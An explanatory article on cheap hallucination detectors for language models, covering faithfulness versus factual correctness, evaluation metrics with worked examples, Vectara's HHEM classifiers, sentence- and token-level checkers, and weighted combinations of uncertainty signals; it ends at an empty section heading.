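# Lightweight hallucination evaluators: combining several signals into a reliability score

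## What a hallucination score measures and what makes it cheap

A large language model writes by choosing likely next words, and the resulting text can be fluent but wrong. A hallucination is content in a model's answer that is false or that the source text behind the answer does not support. A hallucination evaluator is a program that reads an answer and returns a number for how likely it is to contain hallucinations. Companies can use this number to block doubtful answers, choose which ones a human should review, or compare models. Models produce too many answers for people to check each one by hand, so there is interest in lightweight evaluators such as small trained classifiers, formulas that use the model's own word probabilities, and short grading prompts.

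One such evaluator is Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, a small, free classifier that scores how well a source text supports an answer, from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). For the source "The capital of France is Berlin" and the answer "The capital of France is Paris", it returns 0.0111. This low score is correct even though the answer is true, because the score measures only support from the source, and nothing in this source supports Paris.

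That relation is faithfulness, the agreement of an answer with the source text the model was given, whether or not that text is true. Factual correctness is the agreement of an answer with the world, with or without a source text. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful, while "Berlin" would have been faithful but wrong. Which property matters depends on the task. Someone who wants a contract summarised needs to know what the contract contains, so the summary should be faithful. An answer to a trivia question with no document attached can only be checked for factual correctness.

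The literature uses "hallucination" both for content that the source doesn't support and for content that is false. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark the hallucinations in nearly 18,000 answers from systems that give the model reference text along with the request (retrieval-augmented generation). They counted unsupported content as hallucinated even where it might be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record doesn't mention them. They did so because models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, define a hallucination as any content that is not factual, so a true but unsupported statement doesn't count. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, use "faithfulness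 hallucination" for an answer that does not follow the user's instructions, which is a different fault from departing from a source. Two detectors that use different definitions can therefore disagree about an answer even when both work correctly.

### How much text one score covers

Niu and colleagues give an example about ultrasound scans. The source passage recommends a 3D scan between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommended waiting until week 17 to learn the baby's sex, which matches the source, and then booking a 3D scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked only those eleven words as conflicting with the source.

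This answer counts as hallucinated if it is scored as a whole. Scoring by sentence finds one bad sentence among good ones. Scoring by claim, meaning a single checkable statement that a program extracts from the text, splits the bad sentence in two. The claim that weeks 20 to 32 suit a 3D scan is supported, but the claim that the best pictures come in those weeks is contradicted. Scoring by span, meaning a run of words, marks only the eleven words as wrong.

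A longer unit of text, such as a sentence or a whole answer, counts as hallucinated if any part of it is, so the measured rate depends heavily on the unit. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) pooled 6,461 answers from six datasets in which people had marked hallucinated spans, and they label a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span overlaps it. In RAGTruth, 68.6% of the answers that describe a business from structured data contain at least one hallucination, while Huang and Lane count about 4% of the words in the test portion of the same task as hallucinated.

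Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one error. The long answers studied in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) contain about 32 claims each. If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 28% of such answers would contain an error; at 5% per claim, 81% would. A single verdict on a long answer is therefore almost useless to someone who wants to know what to fix. But people agree less on finer verdicts. Niu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans, and the labels limit how finely any detector can be measured.

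### One hundred answers

A small example with invented numbers helps explain the usual measures of a detector. Suppose people have checked 100 answers and found 60 good and 40 hallucinated (the overall share of hallucinated answers in RAGTruth is similar, at 43.1%), and a detector has given each answer one of four scores.

| Score | Answers | Good | Hallucinated | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
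| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

To act on the scores, someone has to pick a threshold, the score below which the system treats an answer as hallucinated. At 0.5 the detector flags the 30 answers in the bottom two rows, and 24 of them really are hallucinated. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 24/30, or 0.80. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that get a flag: 24/40, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

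F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69

Raising the threshold to 0.8 also flags the 0.7 row. Recall rises to 0.75, precision falls to 0.60, and F1 barely changes (0.67), but a reviewer now has to read 50 answers instead of 30. Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are, because when they are rare, most flags fall on good answers.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it always lies between them, which gives a quick check on published results. For an older version of its model, Vectara lists a precision of 67.27%, a recall of 70.81% and an F1 of 90.47%, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 69%.

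Precision, recall and F1 also depend on which class counts as positive, which is easier to overlook. The figures above treat hallucinations as positive. Bouchard and Chauhan label correct answers as 1, so their precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Under their convention, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 54/70, a recall of 54/60 and an F1 of 0.83, while a detector that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.75. An F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class is positive and what share of the answers are incorrect.

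AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table yields 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The detector ranks 1,865 of them correctly, with each tie counted as half, for an AUROC of 0.78.

That calculation uses only the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their values, so about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be good. In the table, the 0.7 row is calibrated but the 0.9 row is not, because ten of its 50 answers are bad when a score of 0.9 implies five. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 would fix this without affecting AUROC, or precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5. A detector that scored all 100 answers 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but would not separate good answers from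 bad ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between each row's score and its share of good answers, weighted by the number of answers in the row. In the table, it is 0.06, mostly because of the top row. Chauhan and colleagues report that the ECE of their best combined scores never exceeds 0.06. That is a good result, but the table shows that with an ECE that low, the answers people are most inclined to trust can still contain twice as many errors as expected.

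Vendors present scores as probabilities. Vectara's customer documentation page *Hallucination evaluation* explains a score of 0.95 as a 95% likelihood that a summary is free of hallucinations and suggests 0.5 as a first threshold. Testing that interpretation requires a batch of checked answers from the customer's own traffic, sorted by score as in the table, because a single answer can't confirm or refute a probability.

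### Where the cost comes from

"Lightweight" has no agreed size, and an evaluator that is cheap in one respect may be expensive in another.

Memory is the most visible resource requirement. Vectara says its free model uses under 600 MB and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a modern desktop processor. At four bytes per parameter, 600 MB holds at most 150 million parameters. The detector that Niu and colleagues trained to mark hallucinated spans has 13 billion parameters, which take up 26 GB even at two bytes each.

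Generating extra answers with the model under test tends to cost more than running the evaluator. Methods that measure agreement between repeated answers ask the model the same question many times. Chauhan and colleagues sampled ten answers per question in their experiments, and Bouchard and Chauhan sampled fifteen, though they say fewer would do in practice. With ten samples, the system generates eleven answers and shows the user one. This work led to a software library, UQLM (*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*), whose developers rate the added cost of such methods as high and their added delay as medium to high.

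A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. In its simplest form, it needs one call per answer, and the price of that call depends on the judge and the length of the source text. Vectara's blog post *HHEM v2* calls judges slow, expensive and in many cases inaccurate, but Vectara sells an alternative.

Token probabilities, the numbers the model assigned to the words it generated, require no extra computation because the model has already produced them. But many commercial providers do not return them, so Bouchard and Chauhan had to leave these signals out for one of their two models, a version of GPT-3.5.

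Fitting the weights of a combined score has an upfront cost because it requires answers that somebody has already graded. Chauhan and colleagues find gains from as few as 100 graded answers, which take an afternoon to grade if they are short and much longer if they are long. Niu and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour and had two of them label every answer. If a score does not carry over to a new task or model, the owner has to have new answers graded with each change.

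The running costs per answer, beyond producing the answer itself, look roughly like this:

| Method | Extra answers from the model under test | Runs of a small classifier | Calls to a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source checker | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement over ten samples | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A source checker is a small trained model, like Vectara's, that scores whether a given text supports an answer. The 20 runs in the agreement row come from a common design that uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier to compare the original answer with each of the ten samples in both directions. The classifier decides whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Checking a long answer claim by claim takes many more comparisons. For example, checking 32 claims against ten samples takes 320 comparisons,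 plus at least one call to split the answer into claims.

### Four things people combine

Many evaluators are advertised as combining several measurements into a single score. They differ in which measurements they combine and in how combining them can go wrong.

Some evaluators combine several signals about one answer. A signal is one measured input, such as agreement between samples or the lowest token probability. Bouchard and Chauhan take a weighted average of several signals, with weights that add up to 1. If agreement is 0.9 with a weight of 0.7 and the token signal is 0.6 with a weight of 0.3, the combined score is 0.81. Each signal estimates the answer's reliability, so averaging can cancel errors, provided the signals are not all wrong on the same answers.

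Combining scores for the parts of an answer works differently. If a text has 31 claims scored 0.99 and one scored 0.05, the mean is 0.96 and the minimum is 0.05. The mean measures how much of the text is sound, while the minimum shows whether any of it is badly wrong, so a tool that labels one as the other will mislead its users.

A judge can also grade one answer on several criteria. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a judge to choose its own criteria and weights for each question, and they average several of its runs per answer. In their worked example, the judge grades the answer "Norway" to a question about which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics (it was Switzerland). It gives factual grounding a weight of 60% and temporal consistency and semantic precision 20% each, and the final score is 1 out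 of 10. Because the criteria measure different things, a weighted sum gives an answer credit for correct dates even if it names the wrong country. A weighted average of grades from 1 to 10 can only be 1 if every criterion gets the minimum, or near it after rounding. The judge found no temporal problem in this answer, so the final score is hard to reconcile with its own analysis.

System-level metrics describe a model or product as a whole rather than individual answers. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, another company blog post, describes a public leaderboard of models' hallucination rates that runs on the commercial version of its source checker. Other system-level metrics combine the error rate (the share of answers that contain a hallucination) with the answer rate (the share of requests the model does not refuse), since a model that refuses every hard question can look very accurate.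 Any rate measured with a detector reflects the detector's mistakes. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table would give an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 40%.

### The dispute

Advocates of lightweight evaluators can cite Chauhan and colleagues, who report that a combined score beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 pairings of model and dataset. Sceptics argue that the test sets inflate detectors' scores. *PARALLAX* (2026) attributes up to 0.43 points of AUROC, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to the way four of six widely used datasets were built, and finds most established detectors near chance once it controls for this. Huang and Lane report mixed results, with trained detectors often doing well on data similar to their training data and worse on other data. The disagreement is over whether combining signals helps enough to justify the extra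 calls and labels, whether a score that works on one task or model also works on another, and whether good test results mean a score can predict which answers will be wrong in real use.

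## Small classifiers that check an answer against its source

The main arguments for using a single small classifier are speed and cost. It runs once per answer and needs no extra generations or calls to a judge model. Vectara says the score takes under 50 milliseconds in most cases on its own platform. Its 2024 blog post *HHEM 2.1* reports 0.6 seconds for a 4,096-token context on a consumer graphics card, compared with up to 35 seconds for RAGAS, which uses GPT-4 as the judge.

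*MiniCheck* (2024) introduces a checker of the same name with 770 million parameters and compares it with GPT-4 on about 13,000 claims, each paired with a document. Checking all the claims cost $0.24 in rented computing time with MiniCheck and $107 with an early-2024 version of GPT-4. At the quoted rate of $0.80 an hour, $0.24 pays for 18 minutes, so MiniCheck checked about 12 claims a second. Its average balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags and the share of good answers that it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

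Vectara also argues that classifiers are more stable than LLM judges. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on RAGTruth, with what it describes as the same prompt template, and got precision and recall that were nearly the reverse of the published figures. It suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime. A downloaded classifier always gives the same pair of texts the same score, so a threshold chosen this year will still work next year if the traffic hasn't changed.

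### From entailment to a support score

Most source checkers start from natural language inference (NLI), because researchers had already collected large sets of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The model card for the first version of Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), Vectara's *Cross-Encoder for Hallucination Detection*, includes the code for turning an NLI model into a source checker:

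1. Take DeBERTa-v3-base, a general-purpose text model from Microsoft, and train it on NLI pairs. For each pair, the network computes three numbers, one for each class.
2. Replace the three outputs with a single one and continue training on pairs of source and summary, labelled 1 if the source supports the summary and 0 if it doesn't. Contradiction and neutral now share a label, because an unsupported statement counts as a hallucination whether or not the source contradicts it.
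3. Convert the output *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

An output of 0 gives a score of 0.5. For the source "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" and the answer "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub", the score is 0.61, from an output of about 0.45. The man probably drank what he bought, but that isn't stated in the source. When the source describes a person on a horse jumping over an aeroplane and the answer describes the person ordering an omelette in a diner, the score is 0.0005, from an output of about −7.65.

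The order of the two texts matters because one text can entail another without the reverse being true. Vectara's card for HHEM-2.1-Open, the current free version, gives a score of 0.6474 to the source "I am in California" with the answer "I am in United States". Swapping the texts lowers the score to 0.1290, since someone in the United States could be in any state. A similarity measure that ignored which text was the source would score both pairs the same. In another example on the card, the source "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the answer "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" score only 0.0543, although they use the same words.

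Swapping the document and the summary when passing them to the classifier is an easy programming mistake, and it gives faithful summaries low scores. A good summary leaves out most of the document, so when the classifier treats the summary as the source, most of the document looks unsupported.

### The versions of HHEM

Vectara released HHEM-1.0 in November 2023. After the NLI training, Vectara trained the model on FEVER and Vitamin C, two sets of claims paired with evidence, and on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Vectara reports an AUROC of 0.872 on TRUE, a collection of consistency datasets, after removing the three sets it had trained on. On SummaC, a collection of human-checked summaries, it reports a balanced accuracy of 76.4% and an AUROC of 0.831.

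HHEM-1.0 accepts at most 512 tokens for the source and answer combined, which is too few for many systems that retrieve several passages. Version 2.0, from April 2024, removed the fixed limit and added German and French. Version 2.1 and HHEM-2.1-Open came out in August 2024. Vectara built HHEM-2.1-Open on FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model trained to follow instructions. The software puts the source and answer into a fixed prompt as premise and hypothesis, with an instruction to determine whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. The network returns a value for each of two labels, "hallucinated" and "consistent", and the value for "consistent" is the score. The model has about 110 million parameters, and its file is 439 MB.

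Vectara illustrates the progress with a summary of the film *Boyhood* that names a director and two writers whom the source doesn't mention. HHEM-1.0 scored the summary 0.9788, and HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.2576. The model card compares the free versions with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on three test sets. Each cell below gives balanced accuracy, then recall for hallucinations, in percent.

| Test set | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1-Open | GPT-4 as judge |
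|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (summaries by older models) | 78.9 / 70.8 | 76.6 / 68.5 | 73.8 / 53.0 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 53.4 / 9.3 | 64.4 / 31.9 | 62.6 / 27.0 |
| RAGTruth question answering | 52.6 / 16.3 | 74.3 / 54.4 | 74.1 / 56.9 |

Vectara concludes that the free model outperforms GPT-4 on all three sets. This is true of balanced accuracy, though the margin on question answering is 0.17 percentage points. Recall matters more to a user. On RAGTruth, the first version performed close to chance, and its successor still misses two thirds of the hallucinated summaries.

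The commercial version, HHEM-2.3, works in 11 languages and is available only through Vectara's platform, so outsiders can test it but not inspect it. Vectara compared it with the free model on test sets split by the length of the source text. On RAGTruth summaries, HHEM-2.3 had a recall of at least 0.758 at every length, while the free model's recall never exceeded 0.377. On interview transcripts, the free model's balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% for sources under 4,608 characters to 62.6% for longer ones, while HHEM-2.3 stayed at about 78%. Vectara attributes the difference to Google having originally trained the T5 family on short texts. But both models did better with longer sources on transcripts of council meetings, so length can't be the whole explanation.

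### The claim that 0.95 means 95%

Vectara's documentation presents the score as a probability, and others do the same. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) explains a score of 0.8 from HHEM 2.1 as an 80% chance of consistency. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also calls the output a probability, but it describes the older DeBERTa version, and Vectara did not announce calibration until version 2.

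Raw classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, an NLI-based detector had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.368, so its scores were off by 37 percentage points on average. The usual remedy is to fit a much simpler function that converts raw scores into the frequency of good answers observed in labelled data. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) lists three common choices. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, and histogram binning replaces each score with the share of good answers among those with similar scores.

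All three are right only on average over the answers used for fitting. Suppose that half of the answers scored 0.8 are news summaries, of which 95% are good, and half are contract summaries, of which 65% are good. The score is then calibrated across the whole set but 15 points too high for the contract summaries. For this reason, *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* uses multicalibration, which corrects scores within possibly overlapping groups of inputs.

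Vectara has published little evidence that its scores are well calibrated. In the post that introduced version 2, Vectara says it calibrated the model on the test portion of AggreFact and on the RAGTruth summaries, both of which are made up of news summaries. The post's score distributions show that most scores were close to 0 or 1 before calibration and less extreme afterwards, when the lower peak had moved to between 0.1 and 0.2. The post doesn't compare the new scores with the share of good answers at each score level. This post, the post on version 2.1 and Vectara's documentation page give no ECE and no results on answers kept out of the fitting. By contrast, Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, define the ECE they use, with eight groups of scores, and report how much Platt scaling reduced it for their own detector.

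Version 2's published accuracy comes from the same two benchmarks. Vectara says it didn't train the model on RAGTruth, but calibration can move an answer's score across the 0.5 threshold, so fitting the calibration on test data can also affect balanced accuracy, precision and recall.

The accuracy figures allow a partial check of the calibration claim. On RAGTruth summaries, version 2 had a precision of 81.48% and a recall of 10.78%. The percentages on Vectara's later model card are consistent with a test set of 900 summaries, 204 of them hallucinated. If version 2 was tested on the same set, it flagged 27 summaries, 22 of them correctly, and passed 873, of which 182 (about 21%) were hallucinated. For the scores to be calibrated here, the summaries that passed must have an average score of about 0.79. If most of them scored 0.95, the claim would be false even on the data Vectara used for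 calibration.

A calibrated score can still catch few errors. On a set where 77% of the answers are good, such a score falls below 0.5 only when the evidence of an error is strong, and Vectara's suggested starting threshold of 0.5 misses most hallucinations. When Chandler and colleagues tested five source checkers, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy varied widely between datasets. Some of this variation would remain even with perfect calibration, because balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold is close to the share of good answers, which also varies between datasets.

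### Scoring sentences and words

HHEM returns one score for the whole answer. Other checkers score smaller pieces, which helps to locate an error and keeps each comparison short.

AlignScore works on sentences. As Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe it, the program cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. A classifier then scores every sentence against every chunk. Each sentence keeps its highest score, because one supporting passage is enough and most of the source will be irrelevant to any given sentence. The final score is the average over the sentences. With *n* sentences, and *a* for the classifier's estimate that a chunk supports a sentence:

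score = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ *a*(chunk *j*, sentence *i*)

Taking the maximum score across chunks can underrate a sentence whose evidence is split between two chunks, because neither chunk supports it alone. Wang and colleagues also found the classifier sensitive to trivial changes. For a source that gives the height of some mountains as "about 2,000 ft", AlignScore scored an answer with "2,000 ft" at 0.9812 and the same answer with "2000 ft" at 0.0214. But it scored an answer that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" at 0.9650. Wang and colleagues cleaned AlignScore's 4.7 million training examples, kept about a tenth of them and added others with altered names and numbers. Their version scored the answer with the reformatted number at 0.8621 and the one with the misspelled name at 0.4381, and it had a higher average AUROC than AlignScore on each of four benchmarks.

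MiniCheck also scores each sentence separately, against chunks of about 500 words, and treats a sentence as supported if its score exceeds 0.5. Its main contribution is its training data. Many sentences contain several facts, and a source may support a fact only when two of the source's sentences are combined. One training claim is that over 5,000 people were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, "a structure with a capacity of 3,000". GPT-4 wrote a document that mentions a former capacity of 1,500 and, separately, a renovation that doubled it, so the document supports the claim only when the two facts are combined. In a second version, GPT-4 left out the doubling, which made the claim unsupported. Pairs like this make it hard for a model to succeed by matching words.

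*MiniCheck* reports that 14,000 such examples, combined with 21,000 difficult NLI pairs, were enough training data. Without the generated examples, average balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. Three of the developers checked 80 of the examples by hand and found that about one label in five was wrong. Splitting each sentence into single facts and checking those raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while increasing the work two- to fourfold.

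*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) checks an answer token by token. It feeds the source, question and answer into ModernBERT, a text model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, though the paper used 4,096. During training on RAGTruth, each answer token is labelled 0 for supported or 1 for hallucinated, and only answer tokens count towards the training error. In use, the model gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated, and the program merges neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span. For example, according to one RAGTruth source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%. The answer has "highest 75%" instead, and a token-level detector should mark those two words.

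The larger LettuceDetect model has 396 million parameters and an F1 of 79.2% for whole answers, against 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo, with hallucinated answers as the positive class. Its F1 for finding the exact hallucinated words is lower, at 58.9%. These scores come from the test portion of the dataset that supplied the training data. F1 for whole answers also varies by task and is 88.5% on descriptions of businesses but 59.7% on summaries. The two released models process 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics card. LettuceDetect now has versions for seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic.

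### Turning several verdicts into one

A checker that scores sentences still has to produce a single number if the application needs one decision per answer. The three simplest rules are the lowest score, the mean score and the share of sentences above a threshold. Two invented answers of five sentences each show how the rules can disagree, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
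| Sentence 1 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Sentence 5 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| **Minimum** | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| **Mean** | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| **Share supported** | 80% | 80% |

Answer A has the higher mean, B has the higher minimum, and both have the same share of supported sentences. A probably contains one plainly false sentence and four sound ones, while B is probably vague or loosely worded throughout. If the fifth sentence gives the dose of a medicine, the minimum is the right rule, because four correct sentences do not make up for a wrong dose. The mean or the share is more informative for comparing two drafts of a long report that an editor will read anyway.

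The minimum also becomes stricter as answers get longer. If a checker wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good sentences, independently, it flags 23% of flawless five-sentence answers and 64% of flawless 20-sentence answers. AlignScore uses the mean. When MiniCheck splits a sentence into facts, it requires support for every fact, which amounts to taking the minimum.

### HHEM in place of KnowHalu

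*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang and Wang, December 2025) tests how much of KnowHalu, a multi-stage detector, can be replaced by HHEM, a small classifier. KnowHalu breaks a question into smaller queries, searches Wikipedia for each, condenses the results into short prose or triples such as (*Star Wars*, was released in, 1977), and has a language model judge the answer against them. Zhang and Wang replaced the judge with HHEM and kept the earlier stages, and they also ran HHEM alone. They used HaluEval, a dataset whose hallucinated answers ChatGPT wrote on request, and cut the question-answering test from 10,000 samples to 1,000 to save computing time.

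The table gives their results in percent, using the prose version of KnowHalu. The true positive rate (TPR) is recall for hallucinations, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good answers that the method passes.

| Task and method | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: KnowHalu | 69.5 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 8 h search, 3 h judging |
| Questions: HHEM alone | 67.2 | 86.6 | 76.9 | 10 min |
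| Questions: HHEM with added check | 78.9 | 85.5 | 82.2 | 1 h |
| Questions: KnowHalu search, HHEM as judge | 54.1 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 8 h search, 10 min judging |
| Summaries: KnowHalu | 68.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 8 h search, 3 h judging |
| Summaries: HHEM alone | 32.2 | 79.4 | 55.8 | 10 min |
| Summaries: KnowHalu search, HHEM as judge | 54.4 | 69.0 | 61.7 | 8 h search, 10 min judging |

On questions, HHEM alone is as accurate as the full procedure. It skips the search, which takes the 8 hours that Zhang and Wang report cutting to 10 minutes. Replacing only the judge with HHEM cuts judging from 3 hours to 10 minutes, but it doesn't shorten the search and lowers accuracy by about three points. So the experiment supports using HHEM when a short, relevant source is already available, but gives no reason to add it to a slow search.

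The best result comes from the added check, which Zhang and Wang call "non-fabrication checking" and explain only briefly. In KnowHalu, this stage looks for answers that are true but too vague or irrelevant, such as "a European language" when the question is which language people speak in Lisbon. A source checker tends to pass such answers because nothing in them conflicts with the source. This would explain why the check raises the true positive rate by almost 12 points and lowers the true negative rate by only one. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* likewise found that HHEM did better when the source text also included the user's question.

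On summaries, HHEM alone misses two thirds of the hallucinated ones, in line with Vectara's own figures for RAGTruth. Zhang and Wang explain that most sentences in a hallucinated summary are correct, so a single score for the whole text stays high. They instead cut the summary into segments, retrieve the matching part of the source for each, and halve the overall score if any segment scores low. Since no score exceeds 1, halving brings every such summary down to 0.5 or below, so at that threshold the rule gives practically the same verdicts as taking the lowest segment score. The halved score can't be read as a probability, even if the original could. The last row of the table appears to show this method. It catches far more hallucinated summaries than HHEM alone but flags more good ones, and its accuracy is still below KnowHalu's.

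### When the source is wrong

A source checker cannot detect that the source is false. If the source gives Berlin as the capital of France, the answer "Berlin" should get a high score. Vectara acknowledges this limit in its documentation, which says the score measures a summary's accuracy only against the search results. If a company's search returns last year's price list, an answer that quotes those prices will pass, and an answer with this year's prices will probably be flagged.

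When an answer is written without a source, the checker has nothing to compare it with. *MiniCheck* includes such answers in its tests by pairing them with documents retrieved afterwards, so the verdict depends on whether the search found the right page.

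## Combining uncertainty signals into one confidence score

A program can gather evidence about a model's answer without a source text by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, looking up how probable each chosen word was, or asking the model to grade what it wrote. Bouchard and Chauhan, of the US healthcare company CVS Health, built the UQLM library around such signals. They argue that no single signal is best everywhere. In their tests, the lowest token probability in an answer was among the best signals on one set of trivia questions but near the bottom on a set of arithmetic problems. They advise users to compute several signals, grade a batch of answers from their own application, and use those grades to decide how much weight to give each signal.

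The confidence score's target is factual correctness, though *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the library of the same name, also counts misleading content as hallucinated.

### The signals

Each signal ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more confidence in the answer. The agreement signals compare the original answer with *m* extra answers, which the same model generates from the same prompt with some randomness in its word choice.

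Exact match rate is the share of samples that are identical to the original:

match rate = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ [sample *j* = original]

The bracket is 1 if the two texts are the same and 0 if they aren't. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for free-form answers, because "1973" and "in 1973" don't match.

Non-contradiction probability uses an NLI classifier instead. For each sample, the classifier estimates the probability that the sample and the original contradict each other, once in each order, and *c*ⱼ is the average of the two estimates:

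non-contradiction = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ (1 − *c*ⱼ)

Checking for contradictions is more lenient, since a sample lowers the score only if it conflicts with the original answer. "Lisbon" and "a city in Europe" don't conflict, so a model that alternates between them can still get a high score.

Normalized semantic negentropy measures how widely the answers scatter in meaning. The program puts two answers in the same cluster if the NLI classifier finds that each entails the other. If *p*(*C*) is the share of all *m* + 1 answers that fall in cluster *C*, then:

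entropy = −Σ *p*(*C*) × log *p*(*C*)

negentropy = 1 − entropy / log(*m* + 1)

Negentropy is 1 if all the answers share one cluster and 0 if each has its own. The formula treats the original answer like any other, so when one answer differs from all the rest, negentropy is the same whether or not that answer is the original. In that case it is 0.75 with five samples and 0.92 with fifteen, so a threshold chosen for one number of samples doesn't suit the other.

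Length-normalized token probability needs no extra samples. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the *L* tokens of its answer:

token probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(1/*L*)

If the score were the product of the token probabilities instead of their geometric mean, long answers would score low merely because they are long. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.95. However, the geometric mean can hide a single doubtful token. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, such as a year, has 0.10, the score is still 0.88, so Bouchard and Chauhan also use the minimum token probability.

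For the self-grade, the model receives the question and its own answer in a new conversation. It must judge the answer correct or incorrect, or say it isn't sure, and the program converts these replies to 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. Sending the same prompt to a different model gives an external judge's grade.

### Fixed weights, tuned weights and logistic regression

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller introduced in 2023, is an early combination of this kind. As Bouchard and Chauhan describe it, the method has two parts. The first, observed consistency, is itself an average of two agreement signals, and the second is the self-grade:

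consistency = α × non-contradiction + (1 − α) × match rate

confidence = β × consistency + (1 − β) × self-grade

The constants α and β are the same for every application, so the method needs no graded answers. But β amounts to a guess about how well a model can grade its own answers, and a value that suits one model and task may not suit another.

Bouchard and Chauhan keep the weighted average, allow any number of signals and fit the weights to graded answers. For *K* signals *s*₁ to *s*_K, the combined score is:

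score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*_K*s*_K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. This keeps the score between the lowest and the highest signal. It also means that fitting can give a useless signal zero weight, but can't reverse a misleading signal by giving it a negative weight.

A user can fit the weights in two ways. The first is to search for the weights with the highest AUROC on the graded answers and then choose a threshold, for instance the one with the highest F1. The second is to search for the weights and threshold together to maximise F1. The first suits someone who expects to move the threshold later, because AUROC measures how well the scores rank all the answers, while the second fits the weights to a single operating point. Both measures depend on the order of the scores and change in jumps as the weights vary, so the library uses a search program that tries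 many sets of weights and keeps the best.

Logistic regression is the standard statistical alternative. It also forms a weighted sum, but with an added constant and no limits on the coefficients:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*s*₁ + … + *b*_K*s*_K

The same S-shaped curve that HHEM uses then converts *z* into a probability, without changing the order of the answers. Unless some signal has a negative coefficient, a weighted average could therefore produce the same ranking. The more practical advantage of logistic regression is calibration, because fitting pulls the scores towards the observed share of good answers, while a weighted average of 0.8 doesn't imply an 80% chance that the answer is good.

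Bouchard and Chauhan tried combining signals with logistic regression in 2025 but dropped it because most of the individual signals performed better. This is strange because logistic regression can reproduce any one signal's ranking by setting the other coefficients to zero, so the problem was probably in how the model was fitted. In a 2026 study of four ways to combine signals, Chauhan and colleagues found that logistic regression offered the best balance of accuracy and stability.

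### One answer, two verdicts

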